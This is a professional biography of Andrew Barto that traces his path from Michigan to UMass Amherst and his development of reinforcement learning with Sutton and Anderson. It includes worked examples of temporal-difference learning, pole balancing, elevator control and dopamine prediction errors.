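# Andrew Barto: a professional biography, from Michigan to UMass Amherst and the Turing Award

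## Michigan, and the question that brought Barto to Amherst in 1977

Andrew Barto (born 1948) is an American computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. With Richard Sutton, his first doctoral student, he laid the foundations of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, without anyone telling it the correct action. The two shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for this work. Engineers now use reinforcement learning in game-playing programs and to train large language models.

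### Student years at Michigan

Barto entered the University of Michigan to study naval architecture and engineering, then switched to mathematics and graduated in 1970. According to the University of Michigan's *Winning the “Nobel Prize” of computing*, he had by then come across Michael Arbib's *Brains, Machines, and Mathematics* in the undergraduate library, and the book introduced him to neural networks, or networks of simple computing units that imitate nerve cells. He also read Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had described neurons as logical switches in the 1940s, and became interested in modeling the brain with mathematics and computers.

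Michigan was a good place for that because its Department of Computer and Communication Sciences had a biological slant, and John Holland, who taught the first course Barto took there as a graduate student, was turning evolution into a method of computation. Holland's genetic algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, such as a thousand possible timetables for a school. The program scores every candidate, selects the best as parents, and produces children by combining pieces of two parents and changing a few details at random. The children form the next generation, and the process repeats. After many rounds, the population tends to contain better timetables than any it started with.

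In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 essay in *Communications of the ACM*, Barto says this course introduced him to the dilemma between exploitation and exploration. Every learner has to divide its time between exploitation, which means using the action that now looks best, and exploration, which means trying actions that may prove better. Similarly, an evolving population has to copy its best members to keep its gains, but it also has to mutate to find better ones.

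Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A gives between 4 and 6 points, 5 on average. Action B gives 8 on average but varies widely, and on the first try it happens to give 2. A learner that always takes the action with the better record will now choose A forever and collect about 5,000 points over 1,000 turns. A learner that takes the other action one turn in ten will soon try B again. If the next two tries give 8 points each, B's average rises to (2 + 8 + 8)/3 = 6, above A's 5, and the learner starts to favor B. It then takes B nine turns in ten and A one turn in ten, which averages 7.7 points a turn. Its total over the 1,000 turns is about 7,650, slightly reduced by the early turns spent mostly on A. But if B were really worth only 2, trying it one turn in ten would lower the average from 5 points a turn to 4.7 for as long as the learner kept doing it, and the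 learner can't tell beforehand which case it is in.

Barto adds that exploration need not be random. A search is exploratory if nobody can fully anticipate what it will find, so an explorer may carry a detailed and accurate map as long as it has blank regions.

For his own graduate research, Barto instead spent five years building models out of cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of identical cells, each in one of a small number of states. At each time step, all the cells update together by the same rule, which depends only on the states of a cell's neighbors. Even a simple rule on a single row can copy a pattern. For example, a rule might make a cell 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors was 1 at the previous step, and 0 otherwise. If the row starts as 11 surrounded by zeros, the pattern becomes 1111 after one step. After two steps it becomes 110011, which contains two copies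 of the original.

Researchers at Michigan had already studied copying of this kind. The mathematician John von Neumann had used cellular automata to study how a machine might reproduce itself. According to the online notes *Cellular Automata*, the philosopher Arthur Burks and the Logic of Computers group at Michigan continued this work after von Neumann's death. Burks described it in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969), a technical report of the department in which Barto then enrolled. Scientists have since used cellular automata to model fluid flow, galaxy formation, earthquakes and the growth of biological patterns (Mitchell, 1998).

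Barto completed his thesis, *Cellular Automata as Models of Natural Systems*, in 1975 under Bernard Zeigler. Judging by the title and the papers that followed, its aim was to work out how grids of this kind can represent processes in nature. *A. G. Barto's Publications* lists a 1978 article on discrete and continuous models and another from the same year on pattern reproduction in "tesselation structures", an older name for cellular automata. It also lists a 1976 paper on a fast way to simulate neural networks, so he still had the interest that began in the library.

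### The Air Force contract

In 1977 UMass Amherst hired Barto as a postdoctoral researcher on a project funded by the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Three professors led it: Arbib, the author of the library book and founder of the university's Center for Systems Neuroscience; William Kilmer, who had worked with McCulloch; and Nico Spinelli, a physician and neurophysiologist. Their task was to find out whether a theory by A. Harry Klopf, a scientist at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, had merit. Klopf held that neurons are hedonists, each acting to get as much pleasure and as little pain as it can.

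The terms were generous. Barto remembers the only "deliverables" as annual reports and a final one, which were easy to write because the group was learning so much. He had no faculty meetings to attend and felt no pressure to publish, and the three leaders left the novices almost entirely alone because they saw them making progress. Barto wrote the final report, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981), with Sutton, who had joined as a graduate student. It gives the dates as 1 September 1977 to 31 August 1980 and names a second sponsor, the Avionics Laboratory at Wright-Patterson. The funding was legally a contract, though people often call it a grant.

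Barto has called the research purely curiosity-driven, and in 2025 he cited it as an argument for public funding of basic science. Spinelli's foreword to the final report describes a more practical objective, which was to study whether goal-seeking elements could serve as components of machines that understand images, recognize speech and make decisions. The two descriptions are compatible, since the foreword also calls much of the work exploratory and the researchers did not have to deliver a device, though the Air Force did have such machines in mind.

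In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a joint interview with Barto in Communications of the ACM, Sutton said that Klopf was disappointed to see machine learning shrink to pattern recognition and so "got the Air Force to fund the program". Klopf then signed off the final report as the Air Force's project engineer. The project was testing his own theory, so his dual role would be more worrying if Barto and Sutton had simply agreed with him, which they did not.

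### Klopf's case against homeostasis

Barto remembers the hypothesis as "kind of a crazy idea", because researchers in those days treated neurons as logic gates. Klopf (1972) had reached it in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* by comparing brains with societies. Both are networks of one kind of element. Both learn, store what they have learned all over the network, and can recover lost functions after losing many elements, whether to a head wound or to a bombing campaign. Klopf guessed that in each case the power to adapt lies inside the single element, and that it is essentially the same in a neuron as in a person. He took from Aristotle the premise that all human action aims at happiness, and reasoned that if neurons adapt as people do, they are hedonists too.

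This argument is weak, and Klopf admitted that his reasoning was less than rigorous. He continued because he thought that experiments on animal conditioning, epilepsy and the electrical polarization of brain tissue supported it. The origin of the idea hardly mattered for Barto's purposes, because the idea led to a mechanism he could program.

In Klopf's model a neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The weights are the strengths of its synapses, the connections through which other cells excite or inhibit it. Pleasure is depolarization, the electrical change that brings a neuron closer to firing, and pain is the opposite change, hyperpolarization. If more depolarization arrives within about a second after the neuron has fired, the excitatory synapses that helped to fire it grow stronger, and the same inputs are more likely to fire it next time. If hyperpolarization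 arrives instead, the inhibitory synapses that were active grow stronger and firing becomes less likely. Over time the neuron tends to increase the quantity

μ = D − H,

where D is the depolarization it undergoes during some interval and H the hyperpolarization. There is a cheap way to make μ large, which is to set every inhibitory weight to zero and every excitatory weight to its upper limit. Klopf saw this and ruled it out, on the ground that a neuron of that sort could learn nothing and its owner would not survive.

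This contradicted the accepted view of what living things seek. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had concluded that much, if not all, of normal adult behavior aims at homeostasis, the state in which an organism's critical variables, such as body temperature, stay within narrow limits. Klopf accepted that homeostasis is essential to life but denied that it must therefore be an animal's main goal, since what an animal seeks may differ from what it needs to live.

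Klopf proposed instead that an animal seeks as much net depolarization as it can get. In his theory, two older parts of the brain, the limbic system and the hypothalamus, send excitation to the brain's command center when its decisions lead toward homeostasis and inhibition when they lead away from it. An animal out of homeostasis therefore cannot get much net depolarization. Homeostasis becomes a subgoal, necessary for the real goal but not sufficient, so the theory can explain why animals spend so much effort on it. Klopf coined the word heterostasis for the condition in which a variable is at its maximum, and called a system that seeks this condition a heterostat. Heterostasis is not a steady state, because the highest attainable value moves as the environment changes, and most heterostats never reach it.

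Barto and Sutton restated the argument in terms of evolution, which makes it much easier to accept. An animal's direct goal may be to have certain sensations as often as possible, and which sensations those are depends on which of its ancestors survived. Survival and reproduction are then side effects of the animal's strategy, but not accidental ones.

Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, credits Klopf with the distinction between seeking to match and seeking to maximize. A thermostat set to 20 degrees seeks to match, but we can also describe it as maximizing the negative of its distance from 20. It is harder to describe a maximizing system as a matching one. A system that seeks the highest value of some quantity, without knowing how high the quantity can go, has no set point from which to measure its distance.

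According to Barto, not all of Klopf's theory withstood examination. He doesn't list the parts that failed, but his final report with Sutton shows where they departed from Klopf. They thought it premature to propose a detailed model of the neuron, and wrote of "adaptive elements" instead. In Klopf's neuron, the same inputs both trigger firing and deliver the reward, and Klopf expected the two functions to interfere at times. Barto and Sutton discussed this conflict in a section of their report, and for some purposes came to prefer elements with separate input lines for reinforcement. The report has no section on Klopf's grander claims that a depolarizing neuron is elementary pleasure and that families and nations are also heterostats.

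Klopf's idea of a learner that maximizes did survive. Barto and Sutton found that hardly anyone had studied learning rules of the kind he suggested, and they judged the potential for progress "very great". In 2018 they dedicated the second edition of their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, to Klopf's memory.

### Rewards are not errors

Most machine learning at the time was supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the correct answer. If a program estimates the price of a house at $300,000 and the label is $250,000, the error is +$50,000. Its sign and size show that the estimate was too high and by how much, so the program can adjust itself to shrink the error. As Barto understood it, Klopf proposed replacing the error with a reward signal, a number that measures how good an outcome was but doesn't show what the learner should have done. Penalties are negative rewards, and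 the learner tries to maximize its total reward over time.

Barto's example in Communications of the ACM is a website that scores each film by the percentage of professional critics who liked it. A score of 62 doesn't show what the film should have been or what would have made it better. A filmmaker who wants higher scores and has no other information must make different films and see how they score.

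The source of a reward can have even less information. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a critic who has never seen the film and judges it by its effect on other people. The body may depend on something similar. It is possible to judge whether a hand reached a cup without knowing anything about the neural firing that moved the arm, and Barto thinks this is probably one reason reinforcement learning matters so much in the nervous system.

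So reinforcement learning can take on problems for which nobody can write down the right answers. A supervised learner is given the correct answer for each example, but a reinforcement learner gets only a reward for the action it took, so it has to explore other actions to find out whether they would have earned more. The learning algorithm therefore constantly faces Holland's dilemma.

The usual name for this process is trial and error, a term Barto has objected to for decades. In everyday use, an error is an attempt that went badly, but in machine learning it is the measured difference between an answer and the correct answer, which a reinforcement learner does not receive. Barto thinks researchers believed they were studying trial-and-error learning when they were studying error correction, and that this confusion helps explain why trial-and-error learning got so little attention. Among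 his evidence, he cites the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, who in 1960 described their supervised learning method by analogy with a boss who looks for a better worker "by trial and error experimentation".

Their mistake is somewhat understandable, because a neural network that corrects its errors also improves over many attempts, and Barto allowed in 1995 that this is "a kind of trial-and-error learning". But an error signal shows which way to change each output, while an evaluation shows at most how well the whole attempt went. Barto preferred the term "generate-and-test" in 1995 and "trial-and-evaluation" by 2025, though neither has replaced "trial-and-error".

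Either substitute shows the resemblance to Holland's genetic algorithms. Barto calls reinforcement learning selectional because, like natural selection, it produces alternatives, tries them and keeps what works, whereas supervised learning is instructional. But a genetic algorithm typically does not tie its discoveries to the circumstances in which they are useful. A reinforcement learner remembers which action worked in which situation, so it has less searching to do when that situation recurs. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had described animals in much the same way early in the twentieth century. His law of effect holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a situation where that action was followed by satisfaction, and he called the process "learning by selecting and connecting".

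## The first research with Sutton and Anderson, 1977 to 1986

As a Stanford undergraduate in the mid-1970s, Richard Sutton tried to read everything in the library on learning and machine intelligence, and most of it disappointed him. "It was mostly pattern recognition," he recalled in Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work* (2025). He knew from psychology that animals do things to get rewards, and Klopf was the only author he found who wrote about learning in those terms. Sutton wrote to Klopf, they met for lunch, and Klopf suggested that he apply to UMass. Sutton graduated in psychology in 1978 and joined the project about a year after Barto. Charles Anderson, a computer science graduate of the University of Nebraska, joined a little later.

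The freedom Barto remembers lasted five years, and he did not have to teach during that time either. The first Air Force contract covered only three of those years, but others followed, and the National Science Foundation later paid for part of the work. The money supported Sutton and Anderson as research assistants. When Barto joined the faculty in 1982, he could also become their official adviser.

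They spent much of this time reading decades of work in psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence, because they had to find out whether Klopf's theory was new to judge whether it was worth pursuing. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (1986), Anderson remembered a lot of "fluff cutting". He thanked Barto for perspectives on learning that ranged from engineering to neural processing, and Sutton for showing him how to simplify a question by isolating the issues.

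### What had happened to trial and error

The reading showed, surprisingly, that learning from rewards, by then neglected, was one of the oldest ideas in the field. Alan Turing had sketched a "pleasure-pain system" in 1948. When no action was specified for a situation, his machine would choose one at random and record the choice provisionally. It would then cancel the record after pain or make it permanent after pleasure. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a network that learned from rewards, which as far as Barto knows was the first machine learning on a digital computer. The network's units behaved very much like Klopf's hedonistic neurons.

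But Farley and Clark ended their paper by hoping for systems that could classify patterns and generalize to new ones, and their second paper, in 1955, dealt only with that. Classification doesn't require rewards, because somebody can label the examples. The best-known neural networks of the following years, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and the ADALINE of Widrow and Hoff, learned by correcting errors. Barto concludes that genuine trial-and-error learning "largely disappeared" from machine learning research.

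Barto has a stake in this story, since neglect by others makes his work look more original, but he does name the exceptions. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned by playing against itself, mathematicians studied simple reward learners called learning automata from the early 1960s, and Widrow himself returned to "learning with a critic" for one paper in 1973. So the neglect was real but mostly confined to artificial intelligence, where by the 1970s most researchers were building expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists. Barto told Communications of the ACM, "We had the luxury of being able to be unfashionable."

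### Learning from delayed rewards

The simplest reward learner strengthens whatever it did just before the reward. This fails when the reward comes late. For example, a checkers program that loses after forty moves receives a penalty only at the end, although its last move may have been the best one available and its fatal mistake may have come on move twelve. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, named this the credit assignment problem.

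Samuel's program partly solved this problem. It scored every position and adjusted its scoring to bring the current position's score closer to the scores of the positions it predicted would come later. A bad move could then lower the score at once, long before the game was lost. Animals seem to do something similar. In the joint interview in Communications of the ACM, Barto traced temporal-difference learning to the finding that predictors of reward come to act as rewards themselves. For example, a dog that has often heard a click before getting food will work to hear the click.

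Sutton turned this into a general method. In every state, the learner predicts how much reward is still to come. The correct prediction is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and it makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, each step of delay takes 5 percent off a reward's value. With γ = 0, the learner cares only about the next step.

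The obvious way to learn such predictions is to wait until all the rewards have arrived and then correct each prediction. As Barto points out, this would take infinite memory and infinite time if the rewards never stopped. But everything after r₁ in the sum is just γ times the sum that starts one step later. A correct prediction therefore equals the next reward plus γ times the next correct prediction, and the learner can check after a single step whether its own predictions fit together in this way. The mismatch is the temporal-difference error:

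error = r + γP′ − P.

Here P is the learner's prediction in the current state, P′ is its prediction in the next state, and r is the reward it receives on leaving the current state. The learner moves P a small part of the way toward r + γP′, which shrinks the error.

The learner corrects one guess using another, so it is not obvious that this should work. Barto compares it to the blind leading the blind, but says the second guess is "slightly less blind" because the target includes r, a reward the learner has observed. If situations recur and the learner keeps to one way of acting, the predictions converge on the correct values under fairly general conditions.

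Barto's example is a monkey that reaches for a piece of food, picks it up and eats it. In a simple numerical version, eating brings a reward of 1, there is no discounting, all predictions start at 0, and each prediction moves halfway to its target. The first time the monkey succeeds, the only error occurs when it eats. That error is 1, and it raises the prediction for having food in the hand to 0.5. On the second success, picking up the food produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the prediction for seeing food within reach rises to 0.25. Eating now produces an error of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the monkey already predicted a reward of 0.5. With more successes, the errors move back to earlier steps, and they disappear once the monkey predicts everything correctly.

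In his 1988 article on temporal-difference methods, Sutton argued that they need less memory than methods that wait for the final outcome, and tend to learn faster from the same experience. For example, someone who forecasts Saturday's weather every day can use Tuesday's forecast to improve Monday's, without waiting for Saturday.

### Balancing a pole

The method first appeared as part of a working controller in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983). In a computer simulation, the controller has to balance a pole hinged at its foot to a cart on a short track. At every time step it must push the cart left or right with a fixed force, without running out of track.

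A control engineer who knows the equations of motion can balance such a pole without any learning. Barto and colleagues made the problem hard by withholding the equations and nearly all of the feedback. The learner received a reward of −1 when the pole leaned more than 12 degrees or the cart ran off the track, and 0 at all other times, with no indication of which push had been wrong. They chose this task because they thought a single element inside a network faces a problem at least as hard, since it too must act without instruction and its actions have delayed consequences. If a single element could balance a pole, that would be some evidence for Klopf's view that the power to adapt lies in the individual neuron.

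The learner measured the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning. Barto and colleagues divided the range of positions into three intervals, speeds into three, angles into six and rates of turning into three, which made 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 162 regions. The learner treated all states within a region as the same. A decoder switched on the input line for the current region and left the other 161 off.

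Two neuron-like elements shared these inputs. The "associative search element", now known as the actor, kept a weight w for each region and pushed right if w plus a little random noise was positive, and left otherwise. All the weights started at zero, so the first pushes were random. As a weight grew, the noise mattered less and the push in that region became nearly certain, which was the system's way of passing from exploration to exploitation. The "adaptive critic element", or critic, kept a prediction v of future reward for each region. After every step, both elements learned from the same temporal-difference error:

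critic: v ← v + β × error × x,

actor: w ← w + α × error × e.

The learning rates α and β set the size of the changes. The trace x is a fading record of how recently the cart was in the region. The trace e is similar but also records the direction of the push, positive for right and negative for left. A positive error therefore makes recent pushes more likely in the regions where they occurred, and a negative error makes them less likely. The idea that recent activity makes a connection "eligible" for change came from Klopf.

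An example with γ = 0.95 shows how the critic helps. Suppose the cart moves from a region with a prediction of −0.5 to one with a prediction of −0.2. Nothing has happened yet, so the reward is 0 and the error is

0 + 0.95 × (−0.2) − (−0.5) = +0.31.

The actor becomes more likely to repeat the push it has just made, even though it received no reward, because the push made a fall seem more distant. If a fall were certain, a prediction of −0.5 would place it about 15 steps away and a prediction of −0.2 about 32 steps away.

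Now suppose that the pole falls from the first region instead. The reward is −1 and there is no further prediction, so the error is

−1 + 0 − (−0.5) = −0.5.

The critic had already predicted half of the penalty, so the actor learns only from the other half. If the critic had predicted −1, the error would have been zero, and the last push would have received no blame. This makes sense because no push can save a pole that is certain to fall on the next step. The blame belongs to whichever earlier push moved the cart from a fairly safe region into one where the pole could not be saved, and that push produced a large negative error when it happened.

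Barto, Sutton and Anderson compared their system with BOXES, a program that Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had described in 1968. BOXES also divided the states into regions. For each region, it recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push to the left and after a push to the right, and it favored the direction with the better record. It could update these records only after a failure, so as it improved and failed less often, it had less to learn from. A critic, by contrast, supplies an error at every step.

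Barto and colleagues ran their system and BOXES on the same simulated pole, and theirs balanced it for much longer. Within 100 trials, each ending in a fall, it was balancing the pole for more than 60,000 time steps, or 20 minutes of simulated time at 0.02 seconds a step. Michie and Chambers had reported 72,000 steps for BOXES, but after 600 trials. These figures come from different simulations, so they are only roughly comparable.

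The result has limits because Barto and colleagues drew the regions by hand and tested the system only on a simulated pole. Drawing the regions by hand gave the learner a good deal of help, since a poor division might have put states that need opposite pushes into one region. The system proved fairly robust in 1985, when Oliver Selfridge, Sutton and Barto used it on pole-balancing tasks that changed, including some in which it had to avoid particular pole positions without being told how. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, had the controller learn on a physical pole in real time, which they believed was a first for reinforcement learning. CODECHECK (2020), a scheme in which reviewers rerun the computations behind published papers, issued a certificate for the 1983 article.

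The paper is now among Barto's most cited, but it received little attention at first. Barto recalls in Communications of the ACM that citations of the group's work were "initially quite low" and accelerated only as reinforcement learning became better understood and more widely used.

### Who did what

In 1995 Barto wrote that the critic's temporal-difference learning rule "is due to Sutton", who was developing it for his doctorate when the two of them and Anderson used it to balance the pole. Sutton's thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, followed in 1984, and in 1988 he referred to the critic as his own. ACM, the computing society that gives the Turing Award, names temporal-difference learning as Barto and Sutton's foremost contribution, and its magazine calls it something "the pair came up with". Barto's account deserves more weight than ACM's summary because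 he would have good reason to claim a share of the credit if he thought he had one.

Barto was more than a supervisor in this work. The algorithm grew out of his and Sutton's joint study of Klopf's ideas and animal learning, and he was the first author of the 1983 paper that combined it with an actor. He describes that system as joint work with Sutton and Anderson and does not divide the credit further. In 2021 the three published *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture*, a retrospective on the project and the earlier ideas that influenced it. They also drew attention to aspects of the 1983 paper that had received less notice than its main contributions.

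Sutton named Samuel's checkers program as the earliest use of a temporal-difference method, and listed similar methods by several others, including the "bucket brigade" of John Holland, who had taught Barto at Michigan. The group did not fully see the connection to Samuel's work at first. When they did, Barto was surprised that his student had improved on a central part of such a famous program.

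### Anderson and the hidden units

The regions in the 1983 system were drawn by hand because a system with one layer of adjustable weights can only use the features its designers give it. To form its own features, a network needs hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the outputs, and a way to train them. Barto's group tried to train them with reinforcement learning alone by treating every unit as a reward seeker, much as Klopf would have wanted. Then David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on backpropagation, which takes the error at a network's output and calculates backward how much each hidden weight contributed to it. Barto recalls that he was "very excited about" his own method, "but backprop is much faster".

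Anderson compared many ways of training hidden units for his 1986 thesis, which Barto supervised. On his test tasks, both backpropagation and the group's reinforcement methods did much better than older techniques. He then combined the two approaches. Backpropagation needs an error, but in a task like pole balancing nobody knows the correct push or prediction from which to calculate one. Sutton's critic produces an error from the learner's successive predictions. Anderson used this error to train one network to evaluate states, with backpropagation adjusting its hidden units, and used reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose actions.

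Anderson tested the system on balancing a pole and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The tasks have little in common, since balancing the pole requires fast numerical control, while researchers usually gave puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi to programs built on symbolic rules. The same design learned both, and Anderson could examine the features that its hidden units had developed.

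Barto calls Anderson's thesis the progenitor of deep reinforcement learning, which trains networks of many layers from rewards. Barto was judging his own student's work, and Anderson's networks had only two layers of adjustable weights, but the thesis already combined a temporal-difference error with backpropagation.

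## Professor, laboratory director and textbook author, 1982 to 2018

Barto joined the UMass faculty as an associate professor in 1982 and became a full professor in 1991. He chaired the computer science department from 2007 to 2011 and retired in 2012, becoming professor emeritus. These dates come from his UMass Amherst faculty profile, *Andrew G. Barto*.

### The laboratory and its students

His research group began as the Adaptive Networks Laboratory (ANW) and later became the Autonomous Learning Laboratory. His faculty profile describes him as a cofounder who co-directed the laboratory until he retired, without naming the other cofounder or co-director. But the laboratory lists him as its only founder and Sridhar Mahadevan as another former director. Mahadevan was probably the co-director but not a cofounder, since his first students there date from the early 2000s and the group was already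 called ANW in 1995. Philip Thomas and Bruno Castro da Silva, who both finished doctorates under Barto in 2015, now run the laboratory together, and much of their research concerns safety.

Barto took on 27 doctoral candidates, according to UMass Amherst's *Positive Reinforcement* (2025), though the laboratory's list has 28 names, including Sutton and Anderson. Vijaykumar Gullapalli worked with Barto on a network that learned to fit a peg into a tight-fitting hole with an imprecise robot arm. Satinder Singh wrote a 1993 dissertation on learning to solve Markov decision processes and now leads a reinforcement learning group at Michigan, where Barto studied. Doina Precup, who graduated in 2000, developed "options" with Sutton and Singh. An option is a course of action that lasts many steps, such as walking to a door and opening it, which the learner can choose as if it were a single action.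 Scott Niekum worked on robots that learn from human demonstrations and later joined the UMass faculty, as did Thomas and da Silva.

"There were periods of time when I could not get funding," Barto said in Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*. He blamed his unfashionable topic, which he refused to change. He gave no dates, but the worst periods were probably not between 1988 and 1997, because Neurotree's *Andrew G. Barto* lists overlapping grants for those years and the Air Force also funded some of his work. The grants include "Neural Networks for Adaptive Control" and another on neural models of learning, so he could evidently raise money for neural networks even if reinforcement learning was harder to fund. According to NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award*, the National Science Foundation supported him through programs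 in robotics, artificial intelligence, cognitive science and computational neuroscience.

### Dynamic programming without the sweeps

Barto and Sutton had taken their ideas mostly from psychology and early artificial intelligence. From the late 1980s, Barto's group also connected these ideas to the mathematics of optimal control. Barto wrote about this connection with Sutton and Christopher Watkins in 1990, and in 1995 he credited earlier work by Watkins and Paul Werbos for it.

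The mathematics starts from a Markov decision process, a model of choice in steps. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities

p(s′, r | s, a),

which give the chance that action a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r. These probabilities must depend only on the present state and action, and not on what happened earlier. The angle of a balanced pole is therefore not enough to serve as a state, because a pole at that angle may be falling or swinging back up. The angle and the speed together come much closer.

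If the probabilities are known, dynamic programming can find the best action in every state. The applied mathematician Richard Bellman introduced the term in 1953. The value V of a state is the total discounted reward that a learner can expect from it if it always chooses the best action, and it satisfies

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states and rewards. Suppose a driver at a fork can take a main road, which always leads to a market worth 4 points, or a back road, which leads half the time to a market worth 10 and half the time to a dead end worth nothing. Without discounting, the main road is worth 4 and the back road 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the fork is worth 5. A driver one junction earlier can then use this 5 without looking any further ahead. The conventional algorithm makes this calculation for every state, then sweeps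 through all of them again, until the values stop changing.

Temporal-difference learning does something similar without requiring the probabilities. A learner that keeps taking the back road moves its prediction a little toward 10 on some days and a little toward 0 on others, and the prediction ends up close to 5. The learner also updates only the states it visits. Samuel's checkers program had passed values back from later positions to earlier ones in the same way. Barto was most surprised that Samuel and Bellman, who both made their main contributions in the 1950s, apparently did not know of each other's work. He and his colleagues have found no publication in which either refers to the other.

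Visiting only some states matters because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables describing them, a problem Bellman called the "curse of dimensionality". Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states. Barto's group calculated that one sweep through them would take the fastest computers of the early 1990s more than 1,000 years. Yet Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned to play near the level of the world's best players from roughly a million games against itself. It combined a temporal-difference method with a neural network, which let it estimate the value of positions it had never seen. Most positions hardly ever arise in play, so the program spent almost no time on them.

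Reinforcement learning was known for being slow, and it was slow compared with supervised learning. Barto realized that dynamic programming was a fairer comparison. In 1994 he and his student Michael Duff analyzed a simpler problem, predicting the score of a fixed playing strategy. They compared averaging over sampled games with two methods that calculate the answer from all the states. The work needed for sampling did not depend on the number of states, and for a moderately accurate answer sampling took less computation in all but quite small problems. Sampling takes a lot of computation when the answer must be very accurate, since halving the error of an average requires about four times as many samples.

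### Four elevators and ten floors

Robert Crites, another of Barto's doctoral students, tried the approach on elevators. Crites and Barto, in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulated building with ten floors and four cars during the afternoon rush, when most passengers are heading down to the lobby. The building has 18 call buttons on its landings and 40 buttons inside the cars, each either on or off. Each car can be in any of 18 combinations of floor and direction. Even if we ignore how long people have been waiting and where they want to go, that makes

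2¹⁸ × 2⁴⁰ × 18⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²² states.

Every car had its own controller, which chose whether to stop at the next floor or pass it. Fixed rules covered the other decisions and prevented a car from, for example, carrying passengers past their floor. The controller learned to predict the future sum of squared waiting times for each of the two actions, using a neural network for the estimates. Two people who wait 30 seconds each add 900 + 900 = 1,800 to the sum, while one who waits 60 seconds and another who walks straight in add 3,600. Squaring therefore discourages the system from making a few people wait very long to help everyone else.

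All four controllers received the same cost signal, so one car could receive a penalty for another car's bad decision. None of them could see what the others were choosing. Crites and Barto tried one version in which the controllers shared a network and another in which each had its own. They trained both for 60,000 simulated hours, almost seven years of elevator operation, which took four days on a workstation. They then compared them with existing controllers on down traffic:

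| Controller | Average wait (seconds) | Wait plus ride (seconds) | Waits over 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECTOR, similar to many real systems | 21.4 | 47.7 | 1.12% |
| FIM, searches for the best assignment of cars | 16.0 | 47.9 | 0.11% |
| ESA, searches for the fastest way to serve everyone waiting | 15.1 | 47.1 | 0.25% |
| Reinforcement learning, shared network | 14.8 | 41.8 | 0.09% |
| Reinforcement learning, separate networks | 14.7 | 41.7 | 0.07% |

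The learned controllers cut the average wait by almost a third compared with SECTOR, but by less than half a second compared with ESA, which had information about queue lengths that a real elevator system would not have. The learned controllers also shortened the whole trip by about five seconds, although Crites and Barto had not trained them to do that.

They still produced the shortest average wait, 16.9 seconds, when some passengers also wanted to go up, which had not happened in training. But about 1.5 percent of passengers waited over a minute, compared with 0.5 percent under FIM. With twice as much up traffic, they did better than FIM on both measures.

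The study was done for the Air Force, and in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks*, Barto (1996) admitted that elevators had no obvious direct relevance to its mission. He chose them as an example of large scheduling problems that standard methods can't solve, and estimated that conventional dynamic programming would take thousands of years. His averages for the learned controllers, 14.4 and 14.9 seconds, differ slightly from those in the conference paper, but the learned controllers still performed best. The comparison covered the best controllers the researchers could find in the literature, so an elevator company might have had a better one.

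No company ever installed the system. Crites took an unrelated job as soon as he finished his doctorate, and the group never worked with an elevator company.

The same project showed that learners with conflicting interests are harder to train. Tuomas Sandholm and Crites had learners play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The learners found the best response to a fixed opponent that copied their previous move but did not perform consistently against other learners. The elevator controllers had avoided this problem because they all shared one reward.

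For Barto, the most important lesson came when he tried to write the elevator system down as a Markov decision process. He could not list the probabilities of each possible next event, even after grouping similar states, because they resulted from the interaction of passengers, buttons and moving cars. The simulator worked without them by producing one next event at a time. A learner can use such samples directly, whereas conventional dynamic programming needs the probabilities. Barto noted that people in other fields who used simulations already knew this advantage, but it was new to him.

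### Dopamine and the prediction error

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in processing rewards. When a monkey received an unexpected reward, the cells fired in a burst. After the monkey had learned that a signal came before the reward, the cells fired at the signal and no longer responded to the reward.

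The cells stopped responding to the food's arrival, so they were not simply signaling rewards. The temporal-difference error changes in the same way. Suppose a light always comes before food worth 1, and nothing predicts the light. Without discounting, a trained learner predicts 0 before the light and 1 after it. The error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the light and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the food. If the food fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and dopamine cells briefly fire less than usual at the moment an expected reward is missing.

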